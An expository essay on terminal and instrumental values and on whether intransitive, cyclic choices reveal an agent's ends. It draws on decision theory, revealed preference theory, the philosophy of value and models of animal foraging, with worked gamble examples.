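# Terminal and instrumental values, and whether intransitive choices reveal an agent's terminal values

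## Terminal values, instrumental values and intransitive choices

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants because the agent expects it to help bring about something else it wants. An agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it wants, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers also call terminal values intrinsic values, final values or ends.

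Observers can't see an agent's terminal values directly. They see only its choices, which are mostly choices of means, such as boarding a bus or buying a lottery ticket. Inferring what the agent ultimately wants from these choices requires an assumption about how they relate to one another. A common assumption is that choices are transitive, which means that an agent who chooses X over Y and Y over Z will also choose X over Z. Sometimes the agent chooses Z over X instead. Its choices then form a cycle, and it is no longer obvious what, if anything, they reveal about its terminal values.

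### The penicillin case

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) drew the distinction with the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to save her life, and he wants to give her penicillin. English uses the same verb for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not depend on any such expectation.

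That works as a first stab, and Yudkowsky at once raises an objection to it. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would weep and withhold the drug. So his wish to save her does depend on consequences after all, and by the definition just given it looks instrumental, which seems wrong. Yudkowsky's way out is to drop English and describe a very simple decision system with four parts:

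- outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- actions: administer penicillin, don't administer it;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1; without it, 0.3 and 0.7.

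The system scores an action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by its probability under that action and adding up the results:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Administering penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher score, so it gives the sister penicillin.

The utility function represents terminal values. The black hole is no longer a problem, because an outcome in this system includes everything that happens, so "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own very low utility. Her life still counts for its own sake, but other things count too and outweigh it.

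Utility is assigned to outcomes, while expected utility is assigned to actions. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky compares confusing them to a type error in programming, where code uses the wrong kind of object. His example is an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants her own happiness, which comes from believing that he is well. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to that decision. The original claim was that she ranks outcomes only by her own state of mind, but the reply is about how the action struck her when she chose it. Selfish and selfless people alike choose what strikes them as the thing to do, so the reply can't show which outcomes she was trying to bring about.

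The four-part system has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return once the agent represents the chain of causes. If some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about, an agent who wants C can plan in two steps, first looking for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B. Car keys have instrumental value for somebody who wants to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, but they lose it if that person learns that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a computational shortcut that an agent should drop wherever the usual link fails. Getting into the car is normally a step towards the chocolate, but not if the person gets in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel. A short entry on the discussion site LessWrong covers the same distinction and warns against adding these values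 together. An agent that added up the value of having the keys, reaching the shop and eating the chocolate would count the same chocolate three times.

Because instrumental values depend on what leads to what, they change whenever the agent's beliefs change, even if its utility function stays fixed. If the brother becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two sets of probabilities swap. Administering now scores 0.3 and withholding 0.9, so he hides the syringe, though he wants the same outcome as before. A brother with the opposite terminal value, who wished his sister dead and had the medical facts right, would also hide the syringe, because with the original probabilities and reversed utilities, withholding scores 0.7 and administering 0.1.

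Real people do not fit the four-part system neatly. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may not notice at once that reducing crime is itself a means of protecting human life and happiness. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot directly read their own values and can only work them out by an error-prone process. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value*, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The formalism therefore describes an agent that separates the two cleanly, and leaves open how closely any actual agent fits it.

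### Ends in Aristotle and Korsgaard

The distinction between terminal and instrumental values is much older than decision theory. Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle arranges human activities in a hierarchy. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding, like every other military action, serves strategy, whose end is victory. He says we choose some things, such as wealth and flutes, for the sake of something else. If we chose everything that way, he argues, the process would go on to infinity and leave desire "empty and vain", so there must be something we want for itself.

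The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recasts the argument as a conversation. Someone asks why it is good to help people in need, and is told that it is good for their needs to be satisfied. Asked why that is good, the other person answers that it pleases them. If the questions continue, the answer must eventually be that something just is good. Monroe Beardsley denied that things with derivative value presuppose anything with value of its own, and held that all value is derivative. He argued in part that nobody could know that a thing had intrinsic value, so such value could play no role in reasoning. The encyclopedia replies that even if we could not know whether anything has intrinsic value, something might still have it.

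Christine Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that philosophers had confused two distinctions. The first is between ends, which people value for their own sakes, and means, which they value for what they bring. The second is between intrinsic value, which comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic value, which comes from some other source. A thing can have final value, meaning that people value it as an end, without having intrinsic value. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake even though its value depends on its role in their kitchens.

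Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but corrects it. Korsgaard had put instrumental value among the ways people value things. Langton points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do, so instrumental value must also be one of the ways things *have* value. She adds cases where the way people value a thing differs from the way it has value. Money has only instrumental value, yet the miser values it for its own sake. A married man treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage. He therefore does not value it as an end, and its useful effects are not his reason for valuing it, or at least not his only reason.

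An agent's terminal values are the things it values for their own sake, whether or not they deserve it. Money is a terminal value for a miser, for example, however foolish that may be. An observer trying to work out the miser's terminal values should therefore report money, rather than whatever a sensible person would want money for.

### Transitivity and cycles

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) defines preferences as transitive if, for all X, Y and Z, an agent who truly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also truly prefers X to Z. Recorded choices can be intransitive even if the agent's true preferences were transitive when each choice was made, because people misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds from one week to the next.

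When an agent chooses between each pair of three options, with no ties, there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six of them match a ranking from best to worst. The other two are cycles, in which the agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, or makes the opposite choice in each pair. No single ranking can produce a cycle, because the agent would have to reject the top-ranked option in favor of a lower one.

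An agent that gives each option one fixed number, and always takes the option with the higher number, cannot cycle. If X's number is above Y's and Y's is above Z's, then X's is above Z's, and there is nothing more to say. Yudkowsky's decision system works this way, with expected utility as the number. Provided its beliefs and its utility function stay put, and each option leads to the same outcomes whatever the alternative happens to be, its pairwise choices always line up in a ranking, whatever it happens to want. (An agent exactly indifferent among three options might wander round in a circle, but only by breaking ties.)

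This is a large part of why economists have been so attached to transitivity. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, write that economists question transitivity less than most other axioms and regard it as a defining feature of rational choice. It is also very convenient, because anyone who knows that an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z can infer that it prefers X to Z. Theorists also have a more practical worry about cyclic preferences, the money pump, which is a series of trades that an agent with such preferences finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

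### Three gambles

Butler and Pogrebna designed a set of gambles to tempt people into cycles. One of their triples will serve as a running example. Each of its gambles has three equally likely prizes, in pounds, and the draws are independent.

| Gamble | Prizes (each with probability 1/3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11.00 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

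Now take an agent with a simple rule: of any two gambles, pick the one more likely to pay the higher prize.

The agent takes X over Y because Y always pays 10 and X pays 15 two times out of three, so X pays more with probability 2/3. It takes Y over Z because Z pays only 5 two times out of three, so Y pays more with probability 2/3. It takes Z over X because Z pays more in five of the nine equally likely combinations of prizes. In three of those five, Z pays 27, which is more than X can ever pay. In the other two, Z pays 5 and X pays 3.

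The agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even though it has followed one rule throughout and made no arithmetic errors. Hugo Steinhaus and S. Trybula described the underlying paradox in 1959 and applied it to steel bars, where bar A can be more likely than not to prove stronger than B, B than C, and C than A. For any three independent gambles, the smallest of the three winning probabilities in such a cycle cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Here the smallest is 5/9, or about 55.6%.

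Someone who cared only about average winnings would rank the gambles Z, X, Y. They would agree with the rule-follower in taking X over Y and Z over X, but would disagree about Y and Z, where the rule-follower takes Y and gives up £2.33 on average. The rule counts how often a gamble wins but not by how much, so it ignores the fact that Z beats Y by £17 when it wins and falls short by only £5 when it loses.

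Ordinary caution about money could easily explain the choice of Y over Z if that were the only choice. Suppose every doubling of a prize adds the same amount of utility, so that the step from £5 to £10 is worth as much as the step from £10 to £20. An agent with this utility function ranks Y, the sure £10, first, with X and Z tied behind it. But such an agent would also choose Y over X, which the rule-follower does not. Caution can change how an agent ranks the options, but the ranking stays transitive. Some consistent agent who values money could make any one of the three choices, but no utility function over the prizes produces all three.

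The rule-follower is invented and doesn't represent the typical person. When Butler and Pogrebna gave these gambles to 100 students, the most common pattern of answers was a cycle in the opposite direction: Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. The invented agent is useful because its procedure is fully known. An observer who saw only its choices would not know the procedure, and could explain what the agent wants in three ways. It might want money and have a poor method of getting it. It might want to pick winners, like a fund manager whose reward depends on choosing the portfolio that comes out ahead. Or its wants might really form a cycle.

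## The view that choices show what an agent values

Economists have mostly preferred to watch what agents choose, although the simplest way to find out why the rule-follower cycles would be to ask it. In revealed preference theory, an agent's preferences are the ranking that an observer can derive from its choices, without using what the agent says about itself.

### Why economists rely on choices

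Choices can be observed, so two people who disagree about what a shopper wants can still agree on what she put in her basket. Choosing one thing also means giving up another. Anyone can claim to love opera, but someone who spends £80 a month on opera tickets has gone without whatever else the money would have bought. An agent's report of its values is only as good as its self-knowledge, which may be poor if Yudkowsky is right that people cannot read their own values directly. Some agents, such as pigeons, make choices but cannot report their values at all.

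Economists also have a political reason to infer what people value from their choices. They then don't have to judge on a person's behalf what is good for her, or find some other way to measure how well off she is. Many behavioral economists must do one or the other because, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) note in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they separate the utility that explains a person's choices from the "true" utility that measures her well-being.

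In *Ethics out of Economics*, John Broome (1999) uses a definition from economics books, that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B given the choice. He thinks it needs amending because it counts some indifferent people as having a preference. Buridan's donkey, halfway between two equally delicious bales of hay, can't decide and starves. A person in its place would just take one of the bales, and the definition would then imply that she prefers that bale, although she is indifferent.

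Broome also gives an example of a preference that doesn't reveal a terminal value. He brushes his teeth thoroughly because he believes it keeps them healthy, but his dentist has been hinting that it wears them out. By the definition, he prefers thorough brushing to a quick swish. But this is a preference for a means, and it would presumably disappear if he came to believe the dentist. So an observer who wants to infer terminal values from choices has to know what the agent believes or offer it options whose consequences it already understands. Gambles with stated prizes and odds come close to being such options.

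### The weak and strong axioms

Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in 1938 with a condition on what consumers buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should never buy the other basket at prices where she could still afford the first. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Applied to menus of any kind, it requires that an agent who takes X when Y is available never takes Y when X is available.

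The rule-follower passes this test. It took X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but it faced each pair only once, so it never reversed a choice. Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom, which covers chains of choices. If an agent takes X over Y, Y over Z, and so on down a chain of any length, it must never take the last option when the first is available. The rule-follower breaks this condition when it takes Z over X.

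No utility function over X, Y and Z can match a cycle of strict choices, because X would need a higher utility than itself. If the number of options is finite and the agent's choices never form a cycle, an observer can rank the options so that the agent always chose the highest-ranked one available. Numbering them from lowest to highest then gives a utility function that matches the choices.

An agent that is merely breaking ties among X, Y and Z still has a utility function. One way to test for indifference is to add a penny to the option the agent refused. If the agent was indifferent, it should now switch.

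An observer can also turn the cycle into a violation of the weak axiom by offering all three options at once. Whichever option the agent takes, it has already rejected that option in favor of one of the other two, because in pairwise choices it chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

### Ranking only what the agent never reverses

A strict follower of Samuelson and Houthakker could say that the theory doesn't apply to agents whose choices cycle. Bernheim and Rangel look for a way to keep choice as the standard even for these agents. They distinguish two readings of ordinary welfare economics. On the first, choices matter because they reveal what a person really wants. On the second, choices offer guidance "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". They adopt the second reading, which Bernheim elsewhere traces to the origins of revealed preference theory.

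They then use a stricter test for ranking x above y. They write x P\* y, and say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, if the agent never chooses y when x is available. A single choice of x over y is not enough, because the agent might choose y from another menu that also contains x.

To apply this to the rule-follower, we need to know which gamble it picks when offered all three. Its rule covers only pairs, but the natural extension is to pick the gamble most likely to pay the highest prize of the three. That probability is 4/9 for X, 3/9 for Z and 2/9 for Y, so the agent picks X.

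| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| X, Y | X |
| Y, Z | Y |
| X, Z | Z |
| X, Y, Z | X |

Bernheim and Rangel use this same pattern, with different letters, as an example. The agent never chooses Y when X is available, so X P\* Y, and it never chooses Z when Y is available, so Y P\* Z. But it chooses Z when offered only X and Z, and X when offered all three, so P\* doesn't rank X and Z. P\* is therefore not transitive, but it contains no cycle.

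P\* cannot cycle if the agent chooses something from every finite menu. If it did cycle, each option in the cycle would have another ranked above it. By the definition of P\*, the agent never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available, so it would choose nothing from a menu of all the options in the cycle, contradicting the assumption.

The proof requires knowing what the agent would choose from a menu containing every option in the cycle. If the observer has seen only choices from the three pairs, P\* is cyclic, like the ordinary ranking. Bernheim and Rangel propose finding out what the agent would choose from all three options, either by offering them together or by predicting the choice from a reliable model of its behavior.

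They also prove that P\* draws more distinctions than any other criterion that never calls an option inferior to something else on the menu it was chosen from. But it leaves some questions unanswered. For example, somebody might pick strawberry jam whenever there is just one other flavor, but take nothing when there are thirty. P\* doesn't settle whether her best option on the large menu was nothing, which she chose, or strawberry, which she chose over every other flavor when the decision was easier.

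Bernheim and Rangel's approach may be enough for a government deciding what to give people. It is less satisfying as a way to find an agent's terminal values, because it deliberately doesn't try to identify the aims behind the choices. Suppose the rule-follower wants as much money as it can get on average but has a bad method for getting it. P\* still ranks Y above Z, although Z pays more on average. Bernheim and Rangel do let an analyst discard choices that the agent made while confused or manipulated, but the analyst needs some justification for discarding them, and the pattern of choices alone doesn't show which ones were confused.

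### Choices that depend on the menu

Defenders of the view can also distinguish the options more finely. The proof that no utility function fits the cycle treats X as the same option whether the agent turned down Y or Z to get it. If "X when Y was refused" and "X when Z was refused" are different options, each can have its own utility, and the contradiction disappears.

Sometimes this is plainly the right thing to do. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a case he credits to the economist Amartya Sen. You are a guest at a friend's house, and she offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one you leave. Between a big apple and an orange, you take the big apple. Between the orange and a small apple, you take the orange. Between the two apples, you take the small one, because it would be rude to grab the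 big one. Your choices form a cycle, but hardly anyone would call you confused. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend an orange is one thing, and taking it and leaving her the small apple is another. With those as separate options, your ranking runs:

1. the big apple, leaving her the orange;
2. the orange;
3. the small apple;
4. the big apple, leaving her the small one.

A menu can also carry information. In an example that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. This breaks the weak axiom. One explanation is that a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook a steak. The diner wants a good dinner in both cases, and the longer menu changes only how good he expects the steak to be. The guest's expectations don't change, since she already knows how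 the big apple will taste, but she also cares about how she treats her friend.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew a more radical conclusion from choices like these, that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, responded by building norms into the theory. A norm can rule out certain options on certain menus, and the test is whether the agent chose the best of what remained. The guest can then have a single ranking (big apple, orange, small apple) and a rule against taking the bigger of two apples. This preserves much of the formal theory, but Sen's point still holds, because the observer has to know the norm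 before checking the choices against it.

Splitting the options also works on the rule-follower if, like the fund manager, it really wants to pick winners. What such an agent gets from holding X depends on the gamble it turned down. Its six possible positions, with their chances of winning, are:

| Position | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| X against Y | 2/3 |
| Y against Z | 2/3 |
| Z against X | 5/9 |
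| X against Z | 4/9 |
| Y against X | 1/3 |
| Z against Y | 1/3 |

If we treat these probabilities as utilities, the agent chose the position with the higher utility every time. A utility function over the six positions therefore fits its choices, although none over the three gambles does.

### States and histories

Contributors to online discussions of decision theory have taken redescription further. An agent might move from state A to state B, from B to C and from C back to A, forever, paying a dollar for every lap. Its preferences over states look cyclic, but it may be ranking whole histories of the world, past and future included. If it likes histories in which it keeps cycling, its ranking of histories can be transitive, and each dollar buys something it values.

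If that is right, the money pump is a weaker argument against cyclic preferences, because an agent that gets the history it wanted has lost nothing by its own standards. Critics object that nobody faces a choice between two complete histories of the universe. They say people have feelings about particular events at particular times, and would compare histories by adding those feelings up. They also say transitivity rules out almost nothing at this level of detail, because an agent could want something completely different at every moment and still have a transitive ranking of histories.

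The reply is that most details of a history make no difference to the agent, so an observer can group histories that differ only in those details. Suppose someone likes to wear green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and will pay a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. She pays repeatedly, but there is nothing wrong with her preferences. Now suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green, and cares only about which shirt she wears on which day and how much money she has. She starts with a ticket for a red shirt, trades it for yellow, trades that for green, and pays a dollar to get back to red. She ends up with the ticket she started with and a dollar less. Ranking histories can justify the carousel rider's choices, because the rider enjoys the trip, but it can't justify hers, because she doesn't care about the trades themselves.

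Whether the defence succeeds therefore depends on whether the agent cares about the route or only about where it ends up, and the agent takes the same path through A, B and C in both cases.

### Broome's limit on redescription

Without some limit, redescription can remove any preference cycle. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the general method. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Ranking the first above B and C, and the second below them, removes the cycle, whatever A, B and C are. But if every pattern of choice can count as transitive, we learn nothing about an agent by calling its preferences transitive.

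Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be up a mountain. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't bother him, because he thinks of that as cultured. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, Maurice has a sensible ranking: staying at home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

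Filipović compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, who wants only a higher return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, or Volkswagen when Renault is. The defence of Maurice's preferences also works for Herb's, even though Herb's seem circular.

Broome replies by restricting the recipe. One way is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to split outcomes as finely as one likes, but require the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Either rule can allow Maurice's preferences, provided that staying at home would be cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. The rules need not allow Herb's preferences if the mere presence of Volkswagen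 on a list doesn't make Fiat shares worse.

Some philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that reason can't condemn a preference on its own, but only a set of preferences that don't fit together. Broome argues that this position can't be maintained, because requiring consistency rules nothing out until we say which differences between options are worth caring about, and saying that means ruling out some preferences on their own.

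Filipović doubts that anyone can apply Broome's rule in harder cases. Suppose Maurice's reason is that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly counts, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse. But to know that, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two outcomes as different. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others.

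Broome's test has a more basic problem for an observer who wants to know what an agent values rather than whether it is rational. The test concerns what it is *reasonable* to care about, but terminal values, like the miser's money, need not be reasonable. If Herb really hates holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, and would give up returns to avoid it, then he wants something besides returns, and an accurate account of his values has to include it.

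Mamou comes closer to what this observer needs. He holds that decision theory always presupposes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that judging whether the description is a good one takes some other theory. He is right that this takes another theory, but the observer still needs evidence of what the agent finds relevant.

In 1996, James Dreier proposed getting evidence by asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home without the cowardice, as it would be if Rome had been the alternative. Maurice can never face this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he would rather be at home, then it was the cowardice that made him prefer mountaineering. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care what the alternatives were, Dreier counts his preferences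 as irrational. The test can distinguish a Maurice who cares about the alternatives from one who doesn't. It works less well on Herb, who, as Filipović points out, could easily give all the right answers. Mamou adds that an observer has to know which options to ask about. He imagines a woman with the same cycle who feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her to compare home with mountaineering reveals nothing, because the alternative affects how she feels about Rome.

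Bernheim and Rangel use a different test for what belongs in the description of an option. They agree that if every feature of a decision were included, no option would ever come up twice, and past choices would be no guide to anything. So they include only features that would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A planner who has to give a person a red car or a green one can go by the color that person would choose, because the color is the same whoever chooses. "Chosen by me today" stops being true once the planner chooses, so it doesn't belong in the description. Maurice's cowardice seems to fail this test, because if a friend books his holiday and leaves him at home, Maurice hasn't refused anything. The same three choices therefore form a cycle on Bernheim and Rangel's way of describing options, but not on Broome's. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will differ over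 which features to include, and they claim only that their method works whichever features are chosen.

An observer who records that an agent chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X uses each letter twice. This assumes that the agent doesn't care which option it turned down, or doesn't care enough for it to matter. The assumption is often safe, since few people would value a sure £10 differently because of the gamble printed next to it. But it is an assumption about what the agent wants, and the observer has to make it before calling the choices a cycle. If the rule-follower wants money, three letters are enough to describe its options, and its choices are cyclic. If it wants to pick winners, each option also has to be described by the alternative it was paired with, which gives six options and no cycle.

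## The view that intransitive choices are mistakes about means

People want a one-in-three chance of £27 for the money it might pay, and hardly anyone wants it for its own sake, so someone choosing among gambles is choosing among means. An agent could want the same thing throughout and still choose intransitively if it is bad at telling which gamble will get it more of what it wants. On this view, an observer who sees intransitive choices should look for a fault in the agent's method of choosing before concluding anything about its terminal values.

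### One mistake is enough

Suboptimal choices don't imply intransitive terminal values. For example, an agent that wants only money and values every pound equally has transitive values, and it would do best to rank the gambles by their average prizes, which gives the order Z, X, Y. But suppose it has never worked out the averages and assumes that the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize is also better for making money. It then makes the same three choices as the rule-follower.

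| Choice | Gamble with the higher average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | X, by £1.00 | right |
| Y over Z | Z, by £2.33 | wrong |
| Z over X | Z, by £1.33 | right |

The agent's one mistake costs it £2.33 on average and turns what would have been a ranking into a cycle. So cyclic choices alone don't prove that an agent has cyclic values. Because the agent is invented, the example doesn't show how often real cycles arise this way.

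Which choice is the mistake depends on what the agent wants. If the agent is cautious enough to rank the sure £10 first, it is right to take Y over Z and mistaken to take X over Y.

For an agent with a strict ranking of the three options, seven of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice contain at least one mistake, but only two of those are cycles. If the agent that wants money wrongly reverses two neighboring options in its ranking, for example by taking X over Z, its choices match a different ranking (X, Z, Y). A single mistake produces a cycle only if the agent takes its worst option over its best. The other cycle requires two mistakes, one on each pair of neighbors.

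This is a little awkward for anyone who thinks that cycles come from carelessness. Careless agents presumably slip most often when two options are almost equally good, but a one-mistake cycle requires a slip on the pair that is furthest apart. A bad method explains such a cycle more easily, because it can fail on a wide gap as readily as on a narrow one. (For someone who ranks gambles by average winnings, the cycle that was most common among Butler and Pogrebna's students takes two mistakes.)

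### Four combinations of values and choices

Values and choices can each be transitive or intransitive, which gives four combinations.

| | Transitive choices | Intransitive choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Transitive values** | Wants money and compares averages | Wants money and picks the likelier winner |
| **Intransitive values** | Has wants that form a cycle, but follows an adviser's ranking | Has wants that form a cycle, and acts on them |

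Suppose the agent with the financial adviser wants X more than Y, Y more than Z and Z more than X, but trusts the adviser, who ranks the gambles by average winnings. On the adviser's recommendation, it takes Z over X, X over Y and Z over Y. Its choices look consistent, although it went against its own wishes once, by taking Z over Y.

An agent's choices can also be consistent because all of them are mistaken. An agent might want money but believe that the numbers printed on the gambles are debts it will have to pay. It would then take the lower average in every pair: Y over X, Y over Z and X over Z. These choices fit the ranking Y, X, Z, and an observer who inferred the agent's values from them would conclude that it likes small prizes. The agent is like the brother who hid the penicillin because he thought it caused pneumonia. It makes three mistakes, while the agent with the cycle made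 only one, so it does worse by its own standards even though its choices look more rational.

### Where the mistakes come from

A false belief about a gamble's prizes doesn't produce a cycle if the agent sticks to it. Suppose an agent calculates averages correctly but misreads Z's top prize as £17. It thinks Z pays £9 on average, so it ranks the gambles in the order X, Y, Z. That ranking is wrong but transitive, because the agent gives each gamble one fixed number. To produce a cycle, the belief has to change between choices, as it would if the agent misread the prize only when comparing Z with Y. A cycle can also come from a false belief about how to compare gambles, such as the belief that the likelier winner always pays more on average.

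Picking the likelier winner is often a good shortcut. If the difference between two gambles' payoffs is distributed symmetrically around its average, the gamble that wins more often also pays more on average. The shortcut fails on Z because so much of Z's value comes from one large prize that usually isn't won. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, describe the same problem in animals. Several rules may work well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may work very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

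Some shortcuts that lead to cycles may be the best method available to a brain that can't calculate reliably. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues use a computational model to argue that intransitive choices can improve accuracy and earnings when random neural activity disturbs the decision. If they are right, some intransitive choices are mistakes only by the standard of an agent whose brain has less of this random activity.

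In one species of nematode worm, intransitive choices seem to start in the senses. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, worms choosing between smells preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers showed that the cycle didn't come from pooling worms with different rankings, and traced it to effects within single sensory neurons. It would be strange to explain such a cycle by the worms' terminal values.

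Agents can also go wrong by considering too few possible outcomes. Suppose an agent wants only money, but judges each pair by imagining one draw from each gamble and taking whichever pays more. Two times out of three it imagines Z paying £5, and takes the sure £10 instead. It is more likely than not to give the rule-follower's answer on every pair, so its most likely set of three answers is the rule-follower's cycle, which has a probability of 20/81, or about 25%. If it imagined thousands of draws and averaged them, it would almost always get the right ranking.

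Other intransitive choices are plain lapses. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that people and animals choose inconsistently because of a trade-off. Representing values more precisely might make a brain's choices more consistent, but it would use more energy. If so, lapses should be rarer when more is at stake. In line with this, *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that hunger made monkeys more consistent, and that one monkey, Ada, chose foods in several cycles when she was full. But a full monkey may hardly care which food she gets, so Ada's cycles could come from choosing arbitrarily between foods she valued equally.

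### Cycles without a mistake

An agent with a consistent end can also choose in a cycle without making any mistake. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models an animal that can forage in three ways. As *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes the model, food is equally nourishing whichever way the animal gets it, but the three ways differ in how likely the animal is to find food and how likely it is to meet a predator. The animal's best strategy for surviving the winter includes intransitive choices when its energy reserves are intermediate.

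The explanation is that an option the animal turns down now may still be useful later. Houston and colleagues compare such an option to insurance against a run of bad luck. Suppose a safe place with little food is close to a dangerous place with plenty. An animal with moderate reserves can try the safe place first, because it can move to the dangerous one if it finds nothing for a few days. Without that fallback, it might need to take more risk now. In a related model, an animal with intermediate reserves should take the riskier of two food sources if those are the only two, but the safer one if a third source is also available. It would use the third source only if it were close to starving.

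Reserves aren't essential to the result. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) found that when food options come and go, the best choices can be intransitive even for an animal that only maximizes its rate of food gain. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the two conditions behind this: the options available now help predict those available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time from the others. It compares the animal to a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time.

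For example, suppose the developer has three months left before she retires and wants to make as much profit as she can. The types of house on the market will not change during that time.

| Type of house | Time to renovate | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | £28,000 |
| B | 2 months | £25,000 |
| C | 1 month | £10,000 |

- If only A and B are available, she has time for one house. She buys A.
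- If only B and C are available, she can do one of each for £35,000, which beats three Cs for £30,000. She starts with B, because £25,000 earns more interest in one month than £10,000 does in two.
- If only A and C are available, three Cs make £30,000, which beats one A for £28,000. She buys C.

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and on each market she makes as much money as anyone could. An observer who writes down only her first purchase sees a cycle. The observer mistakenly treats "C" as the same thing on every market, although it starts a sequence of three Cs on one market and would start something else on another. The economist Herbert Gintis made a similar point about the 2014 result, in a comment that the Santa Fe Institute passed on. He said the choices only seem intransitive, because there are really more than three of them.

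If she had time for only one more house, whatever its type, she would rank them A, B, C, and the cycle would disappear. An experimenter can test this explanation by making it clear that each choice is final and doesn't affect later ones. This may not work with animals. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, point out that animals in laboratory tests may respond as if current options predicted future ones, even when the experimenter has removed any connection. They also note that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including a single choice among whole rules for living, while the choices researchers observe are parts of a long sequence. Veit likewise concludes that we should judge the strategy, rather than each choice, as rational or irrational.

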